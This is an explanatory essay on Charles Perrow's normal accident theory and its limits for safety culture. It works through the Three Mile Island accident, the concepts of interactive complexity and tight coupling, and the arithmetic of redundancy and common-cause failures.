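# Normal Accident Theory and the Limits of Safety Culture

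## What safety culture promises and what normal accident theory denies

Safety culture is the shared values, attitudes and habits that affect safety in an organization. The term spread from nuclear power in the 1980s, and managers and regulators in aviation, oil refining, railways and medicine now use it to explain and prevent accidents. Normal accident theory is less hopeful. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because of how their parts interact and who decides to build and run them. If Perrow is right, better attitudes and training are worth having in a nuclear plant but cannot be the main protection against its worst accidents.

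### Where the term came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary of the international meeting that reviewed the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The group returned to the idea in 1988, in a set of basic principles for nuclear plants. People in the industry were using the term without agreeing on what it meant, so the group then devoted a report to it, IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

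The phrase "safety culture" had appeared in the press slightly earlier. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) traces it to the December 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, when a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. That explanation lost its appeal eight months later, when a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Silbey found no use of the phrase before 1980, about 570 uses in the 1990s, and more than 2,250 articles containing it between 2000 and 2007.

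The advisory group's 1991 definition is still the standard one. It describes safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get, as an overriding priority, the attention they deserve. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), differs mainly in dropping the reference to nuclear plants. Other industries use their own definitions. RSSB, a British rail safety body, notes in *What is safety culture?* that no universal definition exists, and lists candidates ranging from "a set of attitudes, beliefs or norms" to "the way we do things around here". The first places culture in what people think and the second in what they do, which affects how one would try to change it.

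### From values to fewer accidents

The advisory group wrote that, apart from acts of God, any problem at a nuclear plant originates in some way in human error, but that people are also very good at noticing and removing problems before they do harm. It therefore reasoned that a plant would have fewer accidents if governments and company boards declared that safety comes before production and paid for enough staff and equipment to make the declaration credible. Managers would then assign responsibilities, train people, reward good conduct and audit the results. Individuals would respond by questioning what they see and working with care, so they would make fewer errors and catch more of those that remain.

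The argument depends mostly on its last step, which assumes that an alert, well-trained person who cared about safety would have avoided the error behind an accident or caught it in time.

The IAEA report calls safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural", and its recommendations include clear lines of authority, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and enough staff for people to work without undue haste. The group expected readers to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions that organizations could use to examine themselves. But in the foreword to a follow-up report, the IAEA (1998) conceded that, although the definition was widely known, nobody had adequately summarized how to apply it.

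### Reason's account of a safe culture

The psychologist James Reason (1997) gave the best statement of the remedy in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. He complained that the IAEA's definition of safety culture specifies an ideal but not how to reach it, and he set out to explain how.

Reason's starting point is that organizations with good records forget to be afraid. When nothing has gone wrong for years, perhaps the only way to keep people wary is to give them the right information: reports of errors and near misses (events that could have become accidents and did not), along with regular checks on the condition of the system. Where managers and operators have such knowledge, Reason speaks of an "informed culture", which for his purposes is the same thing as a safety culture. It has four components:

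- In a reporting culture, people are willing to report their own errors and near misses.
- A just culture makes them willing, because they trust the organization to treat honest mistakes leniently. Reason rejects a blanket amnesty, since sabotage and recklessness still deserve punishment.
- In a flexible culture, control passes during an emergency from the usual hierarchy to the experts on the spot, and returns to the hierarchy afterwards.
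- A learning culture has the competence to draw the right conclusions from the reports and the will to carry out major reforms.

Reason's examples come mostly from aviation. NASA runs a reporting scheme for the American aviation regulator, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The scheme received over 30,000 reports in 1995. At British Airways, the rate at which crews filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of severe and high-risk reports fell by two-thirds over the last two of those years. The fall is more informative than the rise because greater willingness to report would by itself have increased the number of such reports, but it comes from one airline over a short period.

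He also compared airlines with one another. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42, even though airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards. Reason attributes most of this gap to safety culture. He reaches that conclusion by elimination, but airlines also differ in money, which he acknowledges, and in the quality of their airports and national regulators. Still, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing an organization does affects its accident rate.

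Reason is cautious about trying to change values. He follows the organizational anthropologist Geert Hofstede, who held that deliberately changing the collective values of adults is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Practices are easier to change because they depend on an organization's structures and systems. Reason therefore works on reporting rules, legal protections and lines of command, and treats culture as something that grows out of them. This reverses the first part of the usual chain, putting behavior before values.

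### Perrow's three-part case

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984. The 1999 Princeton University Press edition adds an afterword on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and a postscript on the Y2K computer problem. Perrow later summarized the argument in an encyclopedia entry.

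The first part of the case concerns interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A failure in the middle of the line does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can disturb the other.

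The second part, tight coupling, means there is no slack, so a disturbance in one part of the system reaches others before anyone can step in. A tightly coupled process cannot be paused, its steps must follow a fixed order, and operators have few substitutes for whatever has failed. Complexity and coupling vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex, yet a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow is concerned with systems that have both properties, such as nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions.

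The third part is about power. According to Perrow, "elites in society were causing more and more risky systems" to be built, and trying harder would not be enough to prevent catastrophes. People who choose a faster or cheaper design often do not live beside it. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow separates the risks that a skier accepts from those that a profit-making firm imposes on others and could reduce. He therefore argues that society should abandon some systems with great catastrophic potential, shrink others, and redesign the rest so that their interactions are simpler and their coupling looser. Redesign includes decoupling, which means adding time, barriers or alternatives between parts so that a failure stays local.

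The word "normal" refers to a property of the system, not to how often accidents happen, though it has misled many readers. Perrow writes, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

### Incidents, accidents and system accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow divides a technology into four levels, which a university course review of the book illustrates with a nuclear plant. A valve is a part. A steam generator, which contains many parts, is a unit. The steam generator, its pumps and its piping form a subsystem, the secondary cooling system, and the whole plant is the system. Perrow calls an event an incident if the damage stays within a part or a unit, even if operators have to shut the plant down, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the whole system.

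He then distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that designers could foresee. System accidents, the "normal accidents" of his title, "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both kinds begin with the failure of some part and both can kill, but they differ in whether anyone who designed or ran the system had anticipated the connection between the failures.

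Perrow uses a fire on the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis to show the kind of connection he has in mind. The ship grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The crew felt only a slight jar, but the wreck had cut open a cargo tank where it adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and a spark ignited it. No designer had intended the cargo and the engine to interact, and for several minutes the crew had no way of knowing that they had.

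System accidents are a small minority of reported events. When Perrow wrote, American nuclear operators were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that 90 percent of these concerned incidents and the rest accidents, of which perhaps 5 to 10 percent were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1 percent of reports. The figures are rough judgments, but they leave a great deal of room for ordinary safety work.

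Perrow denies that famous disasters such as Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Safety culture and normal accident theory therefore grew out of different kinds of accident. Safety culture began as a response to Chernobyl, which Perrow considers preventable, while normal accident theory began with Three Mile Island, where he found four failures that operators could easily have handled one at a time.

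### Three claims about culture

Critics of safety culture, and critics of Perrow, often run together three different claims.

Some summaries of normal accident theory come close to claiming that culture has no effect on accidents. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), the American health agency's entry on Perrow's book, describes major accidents as becoming more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". Perrow's own position is milder. He writes that quality control, training and experience "will help, but will not be sufficient", and describes them as ways to reduce the frequency of system accidents themselves. He also praised the reporting scheme for pilots that Reason would later hold up as a model, and wished that nuclear power and shipping had one like it. Reason's airline figures are evidence against the view that culture makes no difference, but not against Perrow's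 position.

A more modest claim is that culture helps, but not enough. Careful people prevent the errors they can recognize, and training prepares them for failures that somebody has thought of. Neither care nor training prepares them for several small failures combining in a way nobody has imagined, and in a tightly coupled system they have little time to work out what to do. A strong culture can reduce the number of small failures, but it cannot eliminate them or remove the hidden connections between parts. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a single accident could do, which is why Perrow would tolerate it in some industries and not in others.

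The third claim is that culture is a product of structure. Writing about mining, Perrow suggests that a "risk-taking, macho culture has probably developed to make sense out of" inhuman work. On this view, a company that lectures miners about caution but leaves the work unchanged has mistaken an effect for a cause. Hofstede's remark about practices supports this view, so Reason accepts part of the claim too. A strict version, in which technology alone determines culture, is harder to defend. If Reason is right about airlines, companies with much the same machines have very different cultures. A defender could answer that structure also includes ownership, competition and regulation, which differ between airlines.

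Perrow's argument depends only on the second claim, and only for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He doubts that the people who ran Three Mile Island had tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he adds that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. His argument would therefore apply even to an organization that chose its culture freely and chose well. The claim that structure produces culture instead helps to explain why preventable accidents keep happening in places where everyone professes to put safety first.

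The main challenge to the second claim comes from high-reliability theory, which holds that organizations can run hazardous technology almost without accidents through suitable design, training and culture. Its proponents, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers that seemed to have very few serious failures. Cooke (2003) explains in *Learning from Incidents* that normal accident theory treats accidents as the inevitable output of complex systems, while high-reliability theory holds that certain characteristics of an organization can prevent them. These cases count against Perrow only if the systems are both complex and tightly coupled, and if their good records owe more to the organization than to luck.

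## How complexity and tight coupling turn small failures into an accident

Perrow's main example of a complex, tightly coupled system was Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, where part of the reactor core melted on March 28, 1979. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in the history of the country's commercial nuclear plants, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health.

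In a reactor of this type, two loops of water carry heat away from the core. Pumps push the primary loop's water through the core under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. That water passes through steam generators, where it boils the water of the secondary loop, and the steam drives the turbine. If the secondary loop loses its water, the core soon loses its cooling. The pressurizer, a tank of water with steam at the top, is attached to the primary loop and controls its pressure. When the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on the tank opens, and it should close once the pressure has fallen.

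### The first eight minutes

Maintenance workers had been using air and water to clear a blocked pipe near the polishers, machines that purify the secondary water. The polishers' valves closed, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that control them. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators began to stop, and within two seconds the turbine shut down automatically. Pressure in the primary loop rose, the relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and halted the chain reaction. All of this followed the design, but radioactive decay, which operators could not stop, was still producing about 6 percent of the reactor's earlier heat.

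Three emergency pumps started in order to supply the steam generators, but a closed valve on each emergency line blocked the water. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but did not notice two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. He had little reason to suspect these valves, which were supposed to stay open except during one test. Workers had closed them for that test two days earlier and may have forgotten to reopen them, though investigators could not rule out that somebody closed them later. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) quotes testimony that the plant had one or two thousand valves, too many to check on every shift, and that staff expected to find one or two out of position from time to time.

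The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. At eight minutes an operator found the closed valves and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem to think about when they had not yet recognized the first.

That first problem was the relief valve, which should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. The same valve had failed once before at this unit, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. The plant then installed the light, which was the only instrument meant to tell them, but Perrow notes that it was wired to show the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position.

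Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure triggered two large pumps, which began injecting about 1,000 gallons of cooling water a minute into the primary loop. The operators had to judge whether the core needed it, but they had no gauge for the water above the core. The NRC explains that a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The crew relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, which was high and rising. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely ("going solid"), because without steam in the tank they would struggle to control the pressure and might damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the pumps came on, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. This reduced the flow by more than nine-tenths, not by about half as Perrow describes.

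This decision did the most to destroy the core, and it followed from what the operators could see and had learned. About a minute later, the water in the primary loop began to boil. Steam in the reactor pushed water into the pressurizer, raising the level there while the core lost water. The crew had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure, at the plant or on a simulator. In Perrow's words, the operators were receiving "correct, but misleading, indications".

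### Two hours with an open valve

The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the primary loop's water escaped in the first 100 minutes, as evidence of a leak accumulated.

One of the plant's procedures gave 200°F in the relief valve's drain pipe as the sign of an open valve, and the crew read about 230°F. But the pipe normally ran close to 200°F because a valve had been leaking for weeks, and the relief valve had just opened, so the shift supervisor put the reading down to leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but the computer printout that showed it was running an hour or more late. At 4:11 an alarm signaled water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. About a hundred alarms had gone off in the first minutes, and one operator later said that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Shortly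 after 5:00 the pumps circulating water through the core began to shake violently because they were now pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared that the pumps or the piping would break, so they followed their training and shut down all four pumps by 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Perrow credits "a fresh arrival" with the insight, but the testimony conflicts. One operator said at one point that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and at another that the crew tried it because they could think of nothing else. The crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour, and by about 6:48 up to two-thirds of the core was above the water.

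The operators are easier to defend for the first ten minutes than for the second hour. By 5:00 they had a hot drain pipe, a flooded sump and low pressure, all of which a leak would explain. But each sign also had a familiar, harmless explanation, and the experts who soon joined them were also slow to work out the cause. Perrow quotes consultants hired by the NRC, who concluded that the human errors were due to "inadequacies in equipment design, information presentation, emergency procedures and training", and not to deficient operators. The presidential commission on the accident blamed the crew more.

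### Had nobody anticipated it?

Perrow counts four failures: water in the polisher system, closed emergency valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading indicator. The count depends on how one divides the events. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, identified six human, design and mechanical failures.

A system accident, by definition, involves an unanticipated combination of failures, but Perrow's own article includes evidence that the combination at Three Mile Island may have been anticipated. In September 1977 the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressurizer filling and cut back water injection. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated urged the company to warn every plant with similar equipment. His memo reached the customer service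 division, which did not act on it. Separately, an engineer at another utility wrote an analysis that described much of what later happened at Three Mile Island. The NRC had it by November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox by April 1978.

Perrow replies that these warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator thousands of event reports a year, and people at Babcock & Wilcox had other safety matters that looked more urgent. Some of the company's experts also believed that leaving the injection pumps on would make the pressurizer go solid, which the crew at Three Mile Island also feared. After the accident, the company told plants to keep the pumps running. Several months later, following the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the company moved back toward the old ones.

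That last episode is the best part of his reply, because it suggests that the missing knowledge was more than a simple rule that a better mailing list would have delivered. But the accident may still not meet the strict definition, because a few engineers had anticipated the central interaction, in which a stuck valve raises the pressurizer level and the rising level leads operators to cut the flow of cooling water to the core. The crew and the people who trained them had not. Three Mile Island is therefore a system accident if "nobody anticipated" means nobody in a position to act in time, and a doubtful case if it means nobody at all. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, sets Perrow's technological explanation against a rival account of major accidents. There is some evidence for a rival account, since the polisher leak had occurred at least twice before and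 the plant was violating its license by running with the emergency valves closed.

### The markers of interactive complexity

To recognize systems prone to such accidents in advance, Perrow listed eight markers of complexity: parts that are close together, shared ("common-mode") connections, interconnected subsystems, few possible substitutions, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, indirect information and limited understanding. Linear systems have the opposite features, such as dedicated connections and direct information.

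When parts share a connection, one fault can reach several of them at once. The polishers' valves depended on a common air system, which is probably how water in the air lines could close them together. A fault can also spread between parts that are merely close to each other. In an earlier, minor accident at Three Mile Island, an operator investigating one problem bumped into some switches and caused another. *Normal Accidents* points out that every system has some links of this kind, because its surroundings affect many parts at once.

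Feedback loops are dangerous when nobody expects them. At Three Mile Island, the loss of water led to boiling, which raised the level in the pressurizer. The operators took the high level to mean there was too much water, so they added less and drained some off, which led to more boiling. The operators were part of this loop, and each correction they made worsened the shortage.

Information is indirect when operators have to infer the state of one thing from a measurement of another. The crew inferred the position of a valve from its power supply, and the amount of water in the core from the level in a different tank. Perrow found the same weakness in the American missile warning system. A faulty 46-cent chip made a routine test message report an attack when it should have reported zero missiles. Staff at the warning headquarters knew what they had set the equipment to send, but they had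 no monitor showing what it sent. They recognized the alarm as false within three minutes because satellites and radar, which gave them independent and more direct information, had detected no launch.

Limited understanding means that even experts do not know everything the process can do. When the core overheated, the metal casing of the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, some of which exploded inside the containment building that afternoon. Perrow maintains that the designers had not thought of this reaction or of steam pockets that could mislead the operators. His claim about the steam pockets is too strong, given the earlier warnings.

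Better instruments can give operators more direct information, and some would have helped, but in a complex system each new instrument is also a new part with its own connections. A Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend a gauge for water in the core because, he said, it would create other problems.

### Why analysis cannot list every interaction

Engineers do test for multiple failures, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three:

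| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

A team could examine all 45 pairs in a ten-part system in a week. Three Mile Island had a thousand valves by the lower estimate, not counting its other parts, and an analyst who spent one minute on each group of three valves would need 316 years. Even that understates the work, because three failures can occur in six orders, and the order may matter.

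The same arithmetic explains why unlikely combinations keep occurring. Suppose that each of 1,000 valves has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of position at any moment, independently of the others. The chance that two particular valves are both out of position is one in a million, which most engineers would feel justified in ignoring. But the chance that at least two valves somewhere in the plant are out of position is about 26 percent. Most such pairs don't interact and do no harm, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones will.

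Training is limited in the same way. Perrow reports that nuclear operators practiced for accidents the designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause. They did not practice for multiple failures because no simulator could have covered the "nearly limitless" possible combinations.

These counts set an upper limit on possible interactions and don't estimate how many actually occur. Perrow writes that most interactions, even in the most complex systems, are linear and visible. Engineers also don't have to examine the combinations one at a time. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that nobody can usually predict every accident in a complex system, but argue that analyzing its hazards can prevent whole classes of accident. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might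 sink. This objection is sound where the final harm is known and there is time to respond to it. Three Mile Island had equipment of this kind, injection pumps that would have kept the core covered whatever the cause of the leak. The pumps failed to protect the core because the operators misread the situation and reduced their flow.

### The markers of tight coupling

Coupling determines how much time people have to understand a problem and what resources they can use while they do so. A tightly coupled process allows no delay, no change in the order of steps and little slack. According to Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, it also has only one method of reaching its goal. Designers must build in any buffers and substitutes beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

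The steam generators at Three Mile Island are the clearest example of a process that left little time to correct a failure. Perrow writes that they could boil dry in two or three minutes, while boiling water reactors from other firms allowed 15 minutes in one case and 30 in another. The emergency valves stayed closed for eight minutes, so with a 15-minute margin the crew would have found them in time, although water would still have been escaping through the relief valve.

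Companies often choose tight coupling because it is profitable. Babcock & Wilcox's design let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved the owner expensive downtime but relied heavily on the relief valve. After the accident and discussions with the NRC, the company arranged for the reactor to shut down whenever the turbine did. This reduced production somewhat but made the valve less critical.

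Improvisation is rare but possible in tightly coupled systems. During the recovery at Three Mile Island, engineers kept the coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One failed fairly quickly under the intense radiation, but the other ran for days, until the water could circulate without it.

### Perrow's grid

Perrow combines the two properties in a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. These are some of his placements:

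| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow considers the complex, tightly coupled systems in the upper right cell of his grid most vulnerable to system accidents. He treats complexity and coupling as matters of degree. Mining, for instance, is fairly loosely coupled because miners can usually seal off the affected area, and slightly more complex than linear because they cannot always foresee where gas will collect. Perrow thinks most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or more loosely coupled. He includes air traffic control among them, though its place on the grid is disputed.

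Perrow placed systems on the grid by judgment rather than measurement, which later exposed it to a charge of circularity. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, because a part with many close links to others can affect them in more ways. If so, the two axes are not fully independent, and we would expect fewer systems in the upper left cell than the chart suggests, though dams show that some do belong there.

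The commentary *Perrow's `System Accidents'* observes that a system's position on the grid is a standing condition, which causes an accident only when some event acts on it. Perrow regards the particular event as relatively unimportant. If the plant's owner had repaired the leak in the polishers, the accident of March 28 might never have begun, but the emergency valves would still have been closed and the relief valve would still have been liable to stick the next time the feedwater failed.

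### Why one property without the other is more forgiving

In a complex but loosely coupled system such as a university, surprises still happen, but people have time to investigate and other ways to get the work done. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, many health care organizations are complex by Perrow's definition, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because some of their processes must finish within a certain time once they begin.

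The earlier accident at Davis-Besse comes closest to testing this idea. The same type of valve stuck open there, and the operators also decided to cut the cooling water. But the reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity, compared with 97 percent at Three Mile Island, so its core had far less heat to shed. The crew found the faulty valve and bypassed it before the core was damaged. This is only one comparison, and the crews may have differed in skill or luck, but it suggests that operators could misunderstand the plant and still avoid disaster when the plant allowed time to correct the mistake.

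Simplicity helps even in a tightly coupled system, because people can see the danger beforehand even if they cannot stop it once it starts. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of a crane carrying a heavy load over a boiler. If the cable snaps, nobody has time to act, but the danger is obvious, so the crane operator avoids that route where possible and a designer can consider covering or moving the boiler. Similarly, engineers know which valley will flood if a dam fails, and a warning gives the people living there a chance to leave. Perrow notes that residents had a few hours' warning before the Teton dam failed in the United States, and only a few people died. At the Vaiont dam in Italy there was no warning, and 3,000 people died.

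## Why backups fail and what "inevitable" means

Three Mile Island had three emergency pumps to supply water to its steam generators, but closed valves blocked all three. The valves had probably been left closed after a single test. The pumps were an example of redundancy, the use of backup parts, people or procedures in case the first ones fail. Engineers rely on redundancy more than on any other method to make dangerous technology safe, and Perrow is pessimistic partly because he thinks it often provides less safety than they expect.

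In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) traces the modern idea of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 wanted to build dependable computers from unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer, which could make the whole system more reliable than any single machine.

Redundancy also lets engineers claim a level of reliability they could never test directly. The American aviation regulator requires that a safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is too long to test. But engineers can test a single part and, if its backup fails independently, multiply the two parts' probabilities of failure.

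### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose each of two backups fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each backup's other failures have probability 0.009 and are still independent, so they coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or roughly 1 in 900, which is about eleven times the 0.0001 for fully independent backups.

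| Number of backups | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A third backup would cut the risk a hundredfold if backups failed independently, but it adds almost nothing when failures share causes. Reducing the proportion of failures with shared causes from a tenth to a twentieth would help much more, lowering the risk with two backups to about 1 in 1,700. Even with a shared weakness, the risk with two backups is a ninth of the risk with one. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, also find that failures are rarely independent but that a redundant part generally makes a system less likely to fail.

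Shared causes can come from the surroundings, the design or the maintenance, and Downer gives an example of each. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines only after the aircraft had dropped out of the ash. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup failed the same way within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same maintenance staff had left the seals off the oil lines of all three engines.

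Engineers can reduce these links by giving the backup a different design or having it measure something else. For example, aircraft can determine their altitude from air pressure, radar and satellite signals. According to Downer, experiments suggest that varied designs are safer than identical copies but less safe than they would be if they were fully independent. Since nobody knows how to measure the remaining dependence precisely, the very small probabilities that engineers get by multiplying individual failure probabilities are less certain than they look.

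### Faults that backups add or hide

The standard example of a safety device that caused an accident comes from the Enrico Fermi reactor in Michigan, which was cooled by liquid sodium. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design, someone worried that fuel from a melted core might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers therefore added sloping metal guides to spread the fuel out and covered them with six thin sheets of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

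Two of the sheets came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the bottom of the core. They obstructed the flow of coolant there, and on October 5, 1966, two fuel elements partly melted. Investigators removed one loose sheet in March 1968. They found the second, bent and flattened, only after draining the sodium later that year. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, judged the second sheet the more likely cause of the blockage. The reactor restarted some years later, although Dulac and colleagues write that the accident permanently disabled it.

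The sheets created a new connection between a device meant to limit the damage from a meltdown and the coolant that prevents one, which illustrates Perrow's point about added complexity. But the sheets were not backups for another part, and the connection was not hard to imagine. Lochbaum argues that reviewers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a sheet broke loose. The operators had also seen abnormally high temperatures in June and August, and had suspected faulty sensors.

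True backups add complexity too, because something has to detect a failure and respond to it. Downer points out that designers cannot simply duplicate the detector, since they would then need another device to manage the duplicates, and so on without end. Detectors also depend on assumptions about how parts fail. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched upward after an accelerometer failed. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken one would put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer mishandled.

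An idle backup can also break without anyone noticing. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticized the rudder controls of the Boeing 737, which had a second sliding part to take over if the first failed. The system rarely used the second part, so that part could stay broken for a long time, leaving the aircraft "a single failure away from disaster".

How long such faults last depends on how often inspectors check for them. Suppose a backup breaks without anyone noticing once in 1,000 days on average, and inspectors repair it whenever they find it broken. With monthly inspections it is broken about 1.5 percent of the time, and with yearly inspections about 16 percent. Conscientious maintenance therefore makes a big difference, although every inspection is also a chance to leave something in the wrong position, as probably happened with the valves at Three Mile Island.

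Some spare parts are dangerous in themselves. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines that each fail on 1 flight in 10. One failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The risks per flight work out as follows:

| Engines | At least one explodes | All fail without exploding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.80% |
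| 3 | 2.97% | 0.07% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.01% | 3.95% |

Two engines are much safer than one, but adding a third and fourth increases the risk of an explosion by more than it reduces other risks. Boeing used a similar analysis, with realistic probabilities, and concluded that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with more.

In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which the crew needed to steer. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) calls this type of failure cascading, because one part damages another, and distinguishes it from failures with a common external cause, such as volcanic ash. He also argues that an earlier article in the same journal exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

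### People who rely on the backup

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who had studied accidents involving American nuclear weapons, extended the argument to people. After September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, because the guards might share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or encourage managers to take greater risks.

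Sagan uses the last of these effects to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the booster rocket, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that the cold would make the first seal slow to close. Sagan writes, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, that four senior managers at the company had favored a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, and both failed.

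There are other explanations. The official inquiry stressed pressure to keep to the schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers were following established rules under which they had gradually come to accept dangerous conditions. One of the Thiokol managers later confirmed that the second seal had been part of their reasoning. His testimony supports Sagan, but it doesn't prove that the managers would have postponed the launch without a second seal.

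Sagan calls the tendency to leave work to others "social shirking". It can affect guards but not aircraft engines, because guards know that there are other guards. Carrol (2004), in *Redundancy As A Design Principle and An Operating Principle*, lists the same risk as "diffusion of responsibility" and adds that engineers base their designs on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

Sagan illustrated the effect with a model in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop 84 percent of attacks, four stop 76 percent, and six stop none, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

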